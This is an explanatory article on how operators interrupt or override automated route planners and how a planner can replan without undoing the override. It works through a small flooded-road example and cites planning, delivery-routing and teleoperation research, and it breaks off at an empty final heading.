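# Human interruption of an AI route planner: how operators override automated plans and how the planner should replan

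## How an automated route planner works and where a person can step in

An automated route planner is software that computes an efficient path to a goal. Phone navigation apps and driverless taxis both contain one. A person, called the operator, usually has the authority to stop or change the plan. The operator may be a driver, a pilot, a dispatcher in an office, or a remote assistant watching through the vehicle's cameras. An interrupt is a signal that halts or pauses the plan while the vehicle is carrying it out, and an override is a human choice that replaces part of the plan.

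Suppose a dispatcher hears that a road ahead is flooded and sends a van down another street. Once the van turns off, the planner computes a new route from its new position. The planner's map still shows the flooded road as open and quick, so the new route leads the van back there. This happens without any malfunction, because the dispatcher changed the van's position but not the information the planner uses to compare routes. This return to a plan the operator has rejected is called the undo problem.

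*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) quotes a Tesla user whose partly automated car missed a planned left turn and carried straight on. The navigation then recomputed the route, and the car "just suddenly turned left across multiple lanes". No person had overridden the car, but the situation resembles an override because the planner had a new position and its old instructions about what counts as a good route.

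The flood example is realistic. The driverless-taxi company Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November 2026 after several cars failed to cope with flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). In April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio had driven into a flooded stretch of road. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) reports the company's account that the car detected that the water might be too deep but only slowed down and kept going.

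### The map, the costs and the search

A planner's map is a graph, a set of places (usually junctions) joined by roads. Each road has a weight, and the weight of a route is the sum of the weights of its roads. The goal is the place the vehicle has to reach, and the objective is the quantity the planner minimises on the way, such as minutes or fuel. A graph with four places and five two-way roads is enough to show the difficulty.

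| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| S to A | 4 |
| A to G | 5 |
| S to B | 4 |
| B to G | 8 |
| A to B | 2 |

The vehicle starts at S and its goal is G. The fastest route, S-A-G, takes 9 minutes. S-B-A-G takes 11 minutes and S-B-G takes 12. The operator sends the vehicle to B because the road from A to G is flooded, which the planner's map doesn't show.

The standard way to find the fastest route is Dijkstra's algorithm, which *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) describes step by step. For every place, the algorithm keeps the shortest time from the start found so far, beginning with zero for S and infinity for the rest. It repeatedly selects the unfinished place with the smallest time and checks whether going through it shortens the time to any neighbour. From S, both A and B get a time of 4. The algorithm selects A first, which gives G a time of 9.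 Reaching B through A would take 6, so B keeps its time of 4. The algorithm then selects B, but reaching G through B would take 12, so G keeps its time of 9. G now has the smallest time of the places left, so the algorithm selects it and the search can stop. When no travel time is negative, a place's time is final once the algorithm has selected it.

A common variant, A* search, ranks each place by its time plus a lower bound on the time left to reach the goal, so it examines places towards the goal first. If the bounds were exact, A would score 9 and B 11, and the search would reach G without examining B.

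Computing time is only a minor obstacle to using an operator's choice. Bast and colleagues found that planners could produce driving directions across a continent in milliseconds or less, and that some could absorb current traffic information in under a second. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithm to beat Dijkstra's time bound on sparse directed graphs, in which each place has only a few roads, as on a road map. Given the same map and costs, every exact method returns a route of the same minimum cost, so a faster search only produces the route sooner.

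### Planning, acting, observing and planning again

A route computed once at the start would soon go out of date, so most systems work in a loop. Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, describe the usual version. The system plans, acts, and updates its record of the current state. If an observation doesn't match what the plan predicted, the system replans from the updated state. This approach is simple because the planner can treat the world as certain and correct the plan afterwards. Wertheim and Brafman also note that such a planner does not reason about uncertainty or act to gather information. In the example, it assumes the road from A to G takes 5 minutes, assigns no probability to a flood, and does nothing to find out why somebody sent the vehicle to B.

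For a road closure, *Traffic-Aware Navigation in Road Networks* (2026) suggests replanning from the nearest intersection to the goal. This is sensible when the closure is on the map. But when the only sign of the closure is an operator's instruction to drive to B, the same method starts a new search at B with the old edge weights, which don't account for the closure.

A new plan depends largely on what information the system gives the planner. In the robot framework of *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026), the planner receives the goal, the current scene, a memory of objects that have gone out of view, the completed actions, the remaining plan and the event that prompted the request. The framework has four kinds of event, none of which is a person stepping in: the first plan, a discovery, feedback from a validation check, and a failure during execution.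 A designer who added an operator would have to create a fifth kind or label the override as one of the existing four. Labeling it an execution failure may lead the planner to try to recover from the override.

*Plover* (2026) describes a language-model agent, an AI system that uses a large language model to choose and carry out a series of actions with tools. The agent operates graphical interfaces on a user's behalf, and either the user or the system can trigger replanning. The plan at time t is P_t = (C_t, U_t), where C_t holds the steps already executed and U_t the remaining steps, which can still be edited. Each update must leave the executed steps unchanged, so C_{t+1} = C_t. Applied to the road network, this rule would keep the drive from S to B on record, but it would not by itself stop the planner from writing B-A-G into the editable part.

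### What an operator can change

An override can act on several parts of the planner's problem, and which part it acts on matters more than it may seem. The last column of the table below shows what the planner would compute from its uncorrected map.

| What the operator changes | An instruction in the example | What the planner computes |
|---|---|---|
| The next move | Drive to B now | A new route from B, with the same map and costs as before |
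| A waypoint | Go to G by way of B | S-B-A-G, 11 minutes, over the flooded road |
| A forbidden road | Do not use the road from A to G | S-B-G, 12 minutes |
| The goal | Go to B and wait there | S-B, 4 minutes |
| The weights of the objective | Count minutes on low-lying roads double | S-B-G, 12 minutes, if A to G is the only low-lying road |
| Who is in control | The operator drives | Nothing until the operator hands control back |

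The dispatcher wants the 12-minute route. Forbidding the road from A to G secures it, because that is a hard constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet however much time that adds. Changing the weights secures it only if the change is large enough. With a penalty of less than 3 minutes on that road, S-A-G would still have the lowest total. Adding a waypoint at B may not secure it, although that seems the natural way to express "go round by B", because the planner can choose a route that passes through B and still uses the flooded road.

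*TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes an early planning assistant built around corrections of this sort. A manager looked at a map of cities and rail links and told the system, by speech, keyboard or mouse, where to send the trains. The researchers deliberately weakened the route planner so that people would have to correct it. It could plan only stretches of fewer than four hops, and it chose among possible paths at random. In one session the manager asked to go from Atlanta to Syracuse via Charleston and Pittsburgh. The system drew a route through Cincinnati and warned of construction there, and the manager asked for Charleston and Buffalo instead. After a two-minute training video, people completed the routing task in 73 of 80 sessions, though the researchers concede that the task was very simple.

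Two of their observations also apply to harder cases. The first is that operators may never say why they reject a plan. The manager in that session had earlier accepted a five-hour delay at Toledo without explanation, which would have contradicted any inference from the Cincinnati correction that the manager disliked delays in general. The second is that when the manager added a constraint, the system preferred the new route that changed the current plan least. Plan repair of this kind, unlike computing a fresh plan, keeps the conversation easy to follow, but it also preserves whatever the operator did not mention, which in the flood example may be the road at issue.

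How long a change should last is a separate question from what it changes. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines interventions as temporary. The automation takes over again after a certain time or event, and any permanent change counts as reconfiguring the system. In one example, a self-parking car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. The driver can take the wheel, make the car change direction at a greater distance from obstacles, or stand in front of the tree. Herrmann notes that in the last case it would help if the car stored the obstacle's position, so that the driver need not keep standing there. The dispatcher has a similar problem, because the instruction "drive to B" leaves unstated nearly all of the override's scope, meaning the places, vehicles and times it covers.

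### Planners that advise and planners that act

A route planner's mistakes can do fairly little harm when it only advises the driver. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) reports that some navigation app users left the recommended route because of conditions missing from the app, then waited for it to re-route. One driver turned off a particular road every time the app recommended it. The app evidently kept recommending the road. This is a mild form of the undo problem, because the driver has to refuse the road again on each trip but still controls where the car goes.

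Refusing a route takes more work once the planner's output moves the vehicle. One participant in the Tesla study said the car sometimes chose a foolish route that was hard to correct in the moment, so the only remedy was to disengage the automation. Another would switch it off, drive round the corner and switch it on again. These drivers wanted to change one turn but had to take over the driving to do it. Passengers in a driverless taxi may have even less control. In *TikTok user @johnnyromano3 captures moment Waymo robotaxi is confused by traffic cop*, a police officer at a parade closure signalled to the people in the car to turn round, and they had to explain that they were not in control of it.

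The same distinction applies to software agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user does the long-term planning and the agent does only what the user has requested or approved. At the second, both can plan and act, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. At the third, there may be no way to take control directly. The user can pause the agent and send it messages asking for changes, and the agent then regenerates the plan. Overrides are most delicate at this level because the new plan depends on how the agent interprets the message. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and that its capability does not determine it.

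### Three readings of an override

A planner can treat the operator's choice as a disturbance, an order or evidence. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) draws these distinctions for robot arms that people push and pull by hand, and they apply to routes with little adjustment.

If the override is a disturbance, the planner should correct for it, as an autopilot corrects for a gust of wind. This assumes that the plan was right and the override took the vehicle off it, which is sometimes true, for instance when an operator has clicked on the wrong junction.

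If the dispatcher's override is an order, the planner should comply. But an order to "drive to B" is fulfilled once the vehicle reaches B, and the planner can then go back to its original plan. Losey and colleagues note that robots that yield to a person's hand, like those that resist it, return to their planned path as soon as the person lets go. Treating the override as an order keeps the planner from undoing it only if the order still applies after the vehicle has carried it out.

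If the override is evidence, the planner should infer why a sensible operator would have made it and change its map or objective accordingly. Losey and colleagues model the person as having an objective that the robot cannot observe, so each push carries information about it. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) applies a related idea to routes, using an operator's joystick movements to predict the intended path when the robot replans. But one move fits many explanations. The dispatcher may know that the road from A to G is under water, or may dislike that road for reasons unrelated to travel time. There may also be a parcel to collect at B, in which case the route should still continue through A, and a planner that had learned to avoid the road would waste a minute.

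Researchers can work out mathematically what a planner will do under each reading of an override, given their assumptions, but they need evidence to tell which reading fits real operators and how often those operators are right. Experiments with pilots and dispatchers provide some of that evidence, though usually in simulators and over short sessions. Tests of language-model agents can check whether an agent keeps to a user's change for the rest of a task. Records from delivery fleets and coding tools cover far more decisions, made by people doing real work, but seldom include the reason for an override. Incident reports often reconstruct the reason, sometimes minute by minute, but only for a small and unrepresentative set of cases that ended badly.

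## How a planner can build the operator's choice into a new plan

Once the van in the flood example reaches B, the planner has to find a route from there to G. On its map, driving through A takes 2 + 5 = 7 minutes and the direct road takes 8. A planner with no record of the override therefore sends the van through A and into the water to save one minute. A search for the fastest route returns that route even if the operator has just steered towards another that is only a second slower.

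Forbidding the planner to return to the situation in which the operator stepped in (here, the van standing at S) does not rule out the flooded route, because the van can rejoin the old plan at A without going near S. The rule does remove the route B-S-A-G, but that route takes 13 minutes and the planner would never have picked it. The table compares this rule with some others for a van standing at B.

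| Rule added to the planner's problem | Route from B | Minutes | Uses the flooded road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B-A-G | 7 | Yes |
| Do not return to S | B-A-G | 7 | Yes |
| Pass through B | B-A-G | 7 | Yes |
| Pass through the midpoint of the road from B to G | B-G | 8 | No |
| Keep the road from B to G as the next stretch | B-G | 8 | No |
| Do not use the road from A to G | B-G | 8 | No |

A waypoint at B no longer helps because the van has already reached it, but one further along the road from B to G can work. If the waypoint is x minutes past B, carrying on from there takes 8 − x minutes and turning round to take the flooded road takes x + 7, so carrying on is quicker when x is more than half a minute.

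Fixing the next stretch is common in delivery routing, though for a different reason. Horváth and Tamási (2024), in *A general modeling and simulation framework for dynamic vehicle routing*, point out that vehicles may have moved on by the time a new plan is computed, so it can help to fix the first part of each route. They found that in most same-day delivery problems, the whole route is fixed once the vehicle leaves the depot. In other problems, the next stop is usually fixed, and only a few researchers let a vehicle change destination on the way.

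This convention protects an override that the planner has already accepted, but it can also delay a new one until the vehicle reaches its next stop. The protection lasts only to the end of the fixed stretch. If the drive from S to B is fixed, the planner can still change the route from B onward. Fixing the road from B to G secures the rest of the route only because that road ends at the goal.

Forbidding the flooded road is the most dependable of these rules because it works wherever the van is. Adding time to the planner's estimate for that road would also work, but the increase must be more than one minute when the van is at B and more than five when it is at A. However, "drive to B" doesn't name the road, so the planner has to find out which road to forbid from another source.

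### Injecting a human action into a plan

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) came across the undo problem while working on how a planner could answer a user who asks why it didn't do something else. Their method runs the plan up to the point where the user objects, inserts the user's action, and replans from the resulting state. The planner can then compare the two plans. The paper describes four possible outcomes, all of which can occur on the road network.

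- The planner reverses the user's action and goes back to the original plan. The van drives from B to S and then takes S-A-G.
- The planner gets back to the original plan after a few more steps. This is B-A-G, and Fox and colleagues note that forbidding a return to the earlier state doesn't prevent it.
- The planner finds a plan that goes somewhere else. Fox and colleagues describe this as a plan for a different goal, but a later version of their diagram has a new plan that never rejoins the old one, which would be B-G.
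- The planner finds no plan. This would happen if the road from B to G were closed as well and the planner knew about both closures.

For the second outcome, they suggest giving the user the cost of each alternative up to the point where the plans meet. The planner's choice takes 4 minutes from S to A and the operator's takes 4 + 2 = 6, so the explanation would be that the detour wastes two minutes. This is correct on the planner's map, but the map leaves out the flood, so it would be a poor reason for the dispatcher to back down. An operator can learn from such a comparison what the planner has assumed, but it can settle which of them is right only if those assumptions are sound.

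Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, built the idea into a tool called XAI-PLAN. The user selects an action in a plan and the tool lists the other actions that were possible at that moment. The user picks one, and the planner produces a new plan that contains it. It can do so in four ways:

1. It plans from the state just after the user's action, with the action that would directly reverse it disallowed.
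2. It plans again from the beginning and treats the user's action as an extra goal, so that no plan counts as complete without it.
3. It does the same but makes the action available only between a start time and an end time. Without these limits, the planner could tack the action on at the end, where it would serve no purpose.
4. It plans in two pieces. The planner first works out how to get from the user's action to the goal. It then works out how to get from the beginning to a state that meets the conditions the second piece depends on, and joins the two.

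### Two trucks and a driver with a long walk

Borgo and colleagues tried these methods on a small delivery problem. Two drivers, two trucks and two packages are at a depot, and each package has to go to a different address. In the planner's first plan, driver 1 takes package 1 in truck 2 while driver 2 takes package 2 in truck 1. Both deliveries finish at time 62 (the example gives no units). The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so they change a single action to load package 1 into truck 1 instead of truck 2.

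If the planner starts from the beginning with that action as an extra goal, it puts package 1 into truck 1, as the user asked, but moves package 2 into truck 2. Both trucks set off as before, with their loads swapped. Adding a time window doesn't change this. The user meant "put package 1 in the truck that already holds package 2", but the action doesn't record that package 2 was already in truck 1. That information was in the state of the depot when the user made the choice.

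If the planner starts from the state after the user's action, it does keep a truck in reserve. By then package 2 is already in truck 1, so both packages travel together. Truck 1 goes to one address and then the other, finishing at time 104.

This method's weakness appears when Borgo and colleagues move driver 2 to a place 60 time units' walk from the depot. The original plan needed both drivers, so it began with driver 2 walking to the depot, and the method keeps that step. Driver 2 then drives truck 1, while driver 1, who was already at the depot, boards the truck that stays parked. The deliveries finish at time 186. Waiting for driver 2 accounts for about three quarters of the extra time, and the rest is an unexplained gap in the example's printed schedule.

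Planning in two pieces avoids the walk. The second piece needs both packages in truck 1 and someone to drive it, and the first piece can achieve that using only driver 1. The plan again finishes at 104. Borgo and colleagues warn that this method can also lose the context of a choice, because the first piece only has to reproduce what the second piece needs. They left two questions to future work, which context matters and how well the tool works for users.

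Their ranking of the methods applies to a plan that hasn't started. Once a plan is under way, the planner can't start again from the beginning, so planning from the state after the user's action is the only one of the four methods that fits. The wasted walk is then a weaker objection, because no method can recover the time if driver 2 has already reached the depot. But if driver 2 is only halfway there, the planner should reconsider the rest of the trip, which it can't do if it keeps every step scheduled before the override.

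None of the four methods would save the van. Each guarantees that the plan includes the drive from S to B, and S-B-A-G includes it. The first method rules out only the drive back to S. A time window controls when the van goes to B, and the two-piece method computes B-A-G as its second piece. To get the right plan from any of them, the dispatcher would have to inject a different action, such as the drive from B to G.

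### Repairing the old plan or starting again

So far the planner has computed each new plan from scratch. The usual argument for repairing the old plan instead is plan stability, meaning how much of the old plan survives in the new one. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared the two approaches when the state of the world or the goal had changed. Their repair program produced more stable plans than replanning from scratch and could produce them more efficiently.

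Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, retested the finding on more than 700 problems from three standard planning domains. They also allowed things to go wrong partway through a plan, whereas the 2006 program could handle changes only before the plan began. Repair kept more of the old plan with both planners they tried. The gain in speed was less consistent. With an extended version of the 2006 program, repair was clearly faster in one domain and about level in the other two. On 17 of the 20 problems about planetary rovers, both approaches took an average of 0.02 seconds, so there was little time to save.

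The 2006 study measured stability by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. Goldman and colleagues criticise this count because it ignores the order of the steps and treats switching from one truck to another as being as big a change as switching from a truck to a boat. They prefer a measure based on how well a computer can compress the two plans together. The simple count is easier to do by hand, but it gives an awkward result for the van.

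The rejected plan had two drives, S-A and A-G. The plan S-B-A-G drops one of these and adds two new drives, so its distance from the rejected plan is 3. The safe plan, S-B-G, drops both and adds two, so its distance is 4. A planner that favours plans close to the old one will therefore choose the flooded road, even if the two routes take equally long. In the truck example, the same count favours the plan the user wanted, because the version with one truck is 8 actions away from the original and the version with swapped loads is 12 away. Stability helps keep a plan recognisable, but whether it helps or hurts an override depends on which part of the old plan the operator objected to.

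Goldman and colleagues' repair program shows how this happens. It records which conditions each step needs and which earlier step supplies them. After a disturbance, it finds the first step whose conditions no longer hold and replans that part, without changing what has already happened. In the flood example, the drive from A to G needs the van to be at A, but the override has put it at B, so the smallest repair is to drive from B to A. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) attributes failures during execution to outside events and other agents' actions. A program designed for such failures will treat an override as a disturbance.

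A designer can keep the benefits of repair by changing the old plan before the planner compares new routes with it. If the planner first deletes the road from A to G from the old plan and then counts the differences, the safe route has a distance of 3 and the flooded route 4. But the planner again needs information about what the operator was rejecting.

Incremental search is easy to confuse with plan repair because it also reuses earlier work. It keeps the results of the previous search and updates only those that a change has affected. The best-known method for moving robots is D* Lite. It searches backwards from the goal, G, and stores each place's distance to it: 5 minutes from A, 7 from B and 9 from S. These distances remain correct as the vehicle moves because the goal does not move. When the road from A to G closes, the algorithm corrects the distance from A and then the distances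 that depended on it, which gives 10 minutes from A, 8 from B and 12 from S. In this small network, every distance except G's has to be updated. On a city map, most places would have routes that did not use the closed road, so the algorithm would leave their distances unchanged.

Koenig and Likhachev (2002), in *Improved Fast Replanning for Robot Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, reported that an earlier method of this type, Focussed Dynamic A*, replanned 10 to 100 times faster than planning from scratch. In experiments reported in *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, D* Lite was at least as efficient as Focussed Dynamic A* and simpler to program. According to IDM Lab's *Fast Replanning*, robotics teams have used variants of these ideas on a Mars rover and on the car that won the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles.

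Unlike plan repair, though, incremental search is not biased toward the old route. If the override has changed only the van's position, the stored distances need no correction, and following them takes the van straight from B to A.

### How far an override reaches and how long it lasts

Once a planner has correctly guessed that the road from A to G is the problem, it still has to decide how widely to apply the ban. A flood temporarily closes the road to every van in both directions, while a low bridge permanently closes it to tall vehicles only. A system could store the ban's scope with the override by recording the road, direction, affected vehicles, and start and end times.

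If the ban stays on after the road has dried out, each van going from S to G takes 12 minutes instead of 9, but if the ban covers only one van, the next one drives into the water. For a suspected hazard, it therefore seems sensible to start with a wide scope and end the ban on an event, such as a driver's report that the road is clear. A wide scope is a worse default for a matter of taste, because it would impose one driver's dislike of a junction on the whole fleet.

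XAI-PLAN's time window gives an action a start and an expiry, and a ban could have the same. Expiry needs care when a vehicle is already on its way. If the ban expires just as the van leaves B for G, turning round is still quicker on the planner's map for the first half minute, so the van would turn round.

When the scope is unknown, a planner can at least check for the undo problem before it issues a new plan. It would compare the new route with the part of the rejected route that the van had not yet driven. If both use the same road, as B-A-G and S-A-G both use A-G, the planner could ask the operator whether that road was the reason for the override. This would keep the van off the road if it was flooded, without banning the road when the van had only gone to B to collect a parcel. Dispatchers with many vehicles may not welcome the extra questions, though.

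Commercial navigation software gives some idea of what happens without such a record. *Continuous replanning*, TomTom's guide for app developers, says that when a driver leaves the route, the software by default immediately computes a new one with the same type of optimisation as before. A developer can instead have guidance stop until somebody supplies a new route. The software treats both a driver who refused a road and a driver who missed a turn as having deviated, and none of TomTom's listed reasons for issuing a new route distinguishes between them.

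The rules are different for a route that a person prepared in advance and imported, which the software tries to preserve. It keeps the driver within 1 km of the imported route and leads them back to a point where they can rejoin it. TomTom found that a fixed distance limit could cause repeated U-turns on sparse road networks. In its example, a driver leaves a motorway at a junction, and the next junction is further away than the limit. The software still treats the skipped stretch of motorway as required, so it keeps sending the driver back to the junction they have just left.

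The remedy is to double the distance after each further deviation until the driver follows the new route. If the distance starts at 1 km, it reaches 4 km on the third deviation. This is a reasonable way to find out how much of the old route the driver is rejecting without asking why. But the driver has to refuse several times before the software drops enough of the old route, so the method suits a driver who has taken the wrong exit better than one who is avoiding a flood.

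TomTom's software keeps searching for better routes after the driver has settled on one, and by default it switches to them automatically. A driver who had chosen B-G could find the guidance changed to B-A-G because that is a minute faster on the map. Developers can instead have the software only propose the new route, which the driver can accept by steering onto it, or have it switch automatically only if the current route is blocked or the battery won't last. The last setting suits an override best because it keeps the operator's choice for as long as that choice remains possible.

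### Locking a diversion

A planner can also switch back because its information keeps changing. Maglaras, Boustras and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Around the Queue*, found this in a simulated system that routes cars to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Roadside units collect reports from passing cars and broadcast new estimates about every two seconds. A car would correctly divert round a queue, and then a later estimate based on fewer reports would send it back, so its final route depended on which estimate had arrived last.

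Maglaras and colleagues' remedy was to lock the diversion, so that a car that has left its default route ignores further estimates for the stretch of road it is on. They tested the lock together with two other corrections, so the results don't show how much the lock contributed. The test had a direct road with two sets of traffic lights and a bypass that was 6% longer and had none. In heavy traffic, the system diverted 92 of the 150 cars on the direct road, and average emissions in that group fell by 7.7%. But it also moved 29 of the 63 cars that had started on the bypass, and average emissions in that group rose by 10.4%. Across all 213 cars, average emissions fell by 3.28%.

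The diversions were all automatic. The lock could easily be applied to human overrides too, but it would need to last longer. A lock on the current stretch would hold while the van drove from S to B and lapse at B, where the undo problem begins, so it would have to cover the road from B to G as well. With this longer lock, the van would stay on that road even after a crash was reported there, but TomTom's exception for blocked routes would prevent this.

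Maglaras and colleagues describe another fault that applies to the flood. A road that no car has reported on keeps its default travel time, which assumes free-flowing traffic. Drivers avoid a flooded road, so no reports come in, and the planner continues to treat the road as quick.

### When no route satisfies the operator

An override can conflict with another requirement of the plan. Suppose the customer at G needs the delivery within 11 minutes of the van leaving S. The flooded route through B takes exactly 11 minutes and the safe one takes 12. If the planner treats the deadline as a hard constraint and the operator's ban as a preference, it will send the van through the water. If it treats the ban as hard and the deadline as soft, meaning that the van may be late at a penalty, the package arrives a minute late. Delivery deadlines are often soft in the research that Horváth and Tamási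 reviewed. Somebody has to decide which constraint takes priority before the conflict arises, because the search only applies the priorities it is given.

If both constraints are hard, there is no acceptable route. When road closures are the cause, a planner can establish this quickly, because Dijkstra's algorithm runs out of places to examine without reaching G. Showing that no plan exists is much harder when the planner must also arrange drivers, trucks and loads. Fox, Long and Magazzeni separate two cases. The operator's action may be impossible in the present state, which software can show by identifying the unmet condition. Or the action may be possible but make the goal unreachable later, which requires a proof. For this they suggest a model checker, a program that tests whether a statement holds in every state a system can reach. If "the goal is not achieved" holds in all of them,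 there is no plan. They acknowledge that such a proof is still some way from an explanation a person could use.

A useful message to the dispatcher would name the constraints that conflict and the consequence of relaxing each. With the deadline, the choice is between arriving a minute late and using the road that the operator closed. The message also has to cover constraints that block every route only in combination. If one dispatcher closes the road from A to G because of the flood and a colleague closes the road from B to G for repairs, the two bans together cut G off. Neither would learn from "No route found" that the other's ban was involved. If the planner ran out of time, it should report that, since the operator may otherwise lift a ban when a longer search would have found a safe route.

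## Designing the control: stopping, pausing, redirecting and taking over

How much a planner learns from an operator depends on which control the operator used. The four main controls are two interrupts, stopping and pausing, and two overrides, redirecting and taking over.

| Control | The vehicle | The plan | The work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Comes to rest | Planner drops it | Stays as it is, perhaps half finished |
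| Pause | Comes to rest for a while | Planner keeps it | Stays ready for the plan to resume |
| Redirect | Keeps moving | Planner replaces some or all of the remaining steps | Stays wherever it fits the new plan |
| Take over | Moves as the person drives it | Planner suspends it, and it goes out of date | Passes to the person |

Stopping and pausing both halt the van, but a stopped van needs a new instruction before it can move again, whereas a paused van continues its old plan when the dispatcher presses "resume". If a dispatcher pauses the van at A because of the flood and later resumes it, the old plan sends it into the water. Pausing works well for letting an ambulance pass, but it is a poor way to reject a route unless the operator can edit the plan before resuming.

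### Stopping in a safe place

Stopping at once can be dangerous, for example in the fast lane of a motorway. Engineers therefore define a state that the vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines this state as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. The right form depends on the vehicle and the fault. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt where it is.

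International rules leave it fairly open where a driverless vehicle should stop. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for driverless systems in June 2026. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should finish fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking spot, and these places affect the traffic behind very differently. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an objection from SAE, an engineering standards body, that the text does not define an unsafe stopping place or require a report when a vehicle stops in one.

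To stop safely, the system has to find a suitable place and plan a path to it. This is a problem if the operator pressed the button because the planner was going wrong. The nearest lay-by might, for example, be on the far side of a flooded stretch of road. There is a case for two stop controls, one that pulls over somewhere suitable and one that halts in the lane when the road ahead is dangerous.

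### Delay between the command and its effect

A remote operator sees a delayed picture, and the vehicle keeps moving until the operator's command arrives. At 50 km/h, a van travels about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds.

Steering seems to tolerate delay up to a point and then deteriorate quickly. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) delayed the camera picture in 180 simulated drives. The vehicle kept its lane reliably when the one-way delay was below 150 milliseconds, but the share of completed drives fell sharply beyond 225 milliseconds. An automatic lane-keeping program did the driving, so the result may not carry over to people. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steered a mobile robot, and their speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds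 of delay.

The network causes only part of the delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that a real vehicle could take up to 750 milliseconds to respond to remote steering, partly because of the steering system itself. The researchers considered remote driving safe only below 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, the vehicle travels about 4 metres in 750 milliseconds, the same distance it would travel in 300 milliseconds at 50 km/h.

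These limits apply to steering. An instruction such as "drive to B" means the same thing a second later unless the van has passed the turning. In that case the planner should work out another way to B or ask again, so a redirect should name the junction it refers to. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office into seven US companies, found average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds among those that gave figures. It noted that no research or federal standard had established how much delay makes remote advice dangerous.

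### From steering to choosing a path

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts remote-operation designs into six groups. In designs further down the table, the operator drives less and the vehicle's own software has to do more.

| Design | What the operator supplies | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steering, throttle and braking | Carries out the commands |
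| Shared control | The same | Carries them out unless they would cause a collision or take it off the road |
| Trajectory guidance | A path and the speed along it | Follows them |
| Waypoint guidance | Points on a map or camera image | Fits a path to the points and may deviate from it |
| Interactive path planning | A choice among computed paths | Computes the options, refines the chosen one and drives it |
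| Perception modification | A correction to what the vehicle has detected | Plans and drives with the corrected information |

Direct control works even when the vehicle's perception and planning have failed, but it depends heavily on a fast, stable connection. Trajectory guidance offers some protection against losing that connection. In one version, the operator sends the path in segments of several metres, and the vehicle stops at the end of a segment if no more have arrived. Another version turns every steering command into a trajectory that ends in a standstill. In both, the last instruction the vehicle receives already includes a stop, though perhaps not in a good place.

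The survey deals with short paths around obstacles, but the designs have counterparts in route planning. Choosing among computed paths works only if the options differ in a way that matters to the operator. In the flood example, the three fastest routes take 9, 11 and 12 minutes, and the first two both use the flooded road, so a menu of two would give the dispatcher no safe option. The systems in the survey partly address this by grouping similar paths and offering the best one from each group.

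Perception modification comes closest to solving the undo problem. The operator draws a polygon around an object and marks the area as free space or as an obstacle. This is meant to free a vehicle that has stopped for something harmless, but an operator could also mark floodwater as an obstacle. The planner could then use that previously missing information in every later search.

Commercial practice in 2026 is mostly advisory. Nearly all the companies in Senator Markey's inquiry said their remote staff only advise the vehicles. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo's staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, though The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that this had happened only in training. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its trucks act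 on a suggestion only if they can do so safely. The shuttle company May Mobility said in a letter released with Aurora's that its software could reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.

A safety veto of this kind is reasonable because the operator may be working from outdated information, but it should cover only safety. If the planner could also reject a detour because it takes a minute longer, the operator could no longer override the planner.

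Research since the survey has moved in the same direction. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) used an expert workshop to seek a set of designs that could cover most situations. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) reports that the workshop's eight experts favoured a combination of shared control, selection among computed paths, and perception modification. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) tested a touch-screen interface for high-level commands with 14 experienced remote operators.

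Colley and colleagues compared three ways of guiding a vehicle remotely: drawing a path with the mouse, clicking waypoints and picking one of the paths offered. Twenty-three people with no experience of remote operation guided between one and four simulated vehicles through roadworks, with two minutes to deal with all of them. Picking a path had the highest average usability score, 82 out of 100, compared with 65 for waypoints and 58 for drawing. It also had the lowest workload. Drawing left the most requests unresolved, especially with four vehicles.

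The experiment had no transmission delay, and it assumed that the vehicle could always compute suitable paths but might lack the permission or confidence to drive them. That assumption fits roadworks, where the operator can see which option is right. The results apply less well to a flood missing from the map, because the safe route may not be among the options the vehicle offers.

### Handing back control

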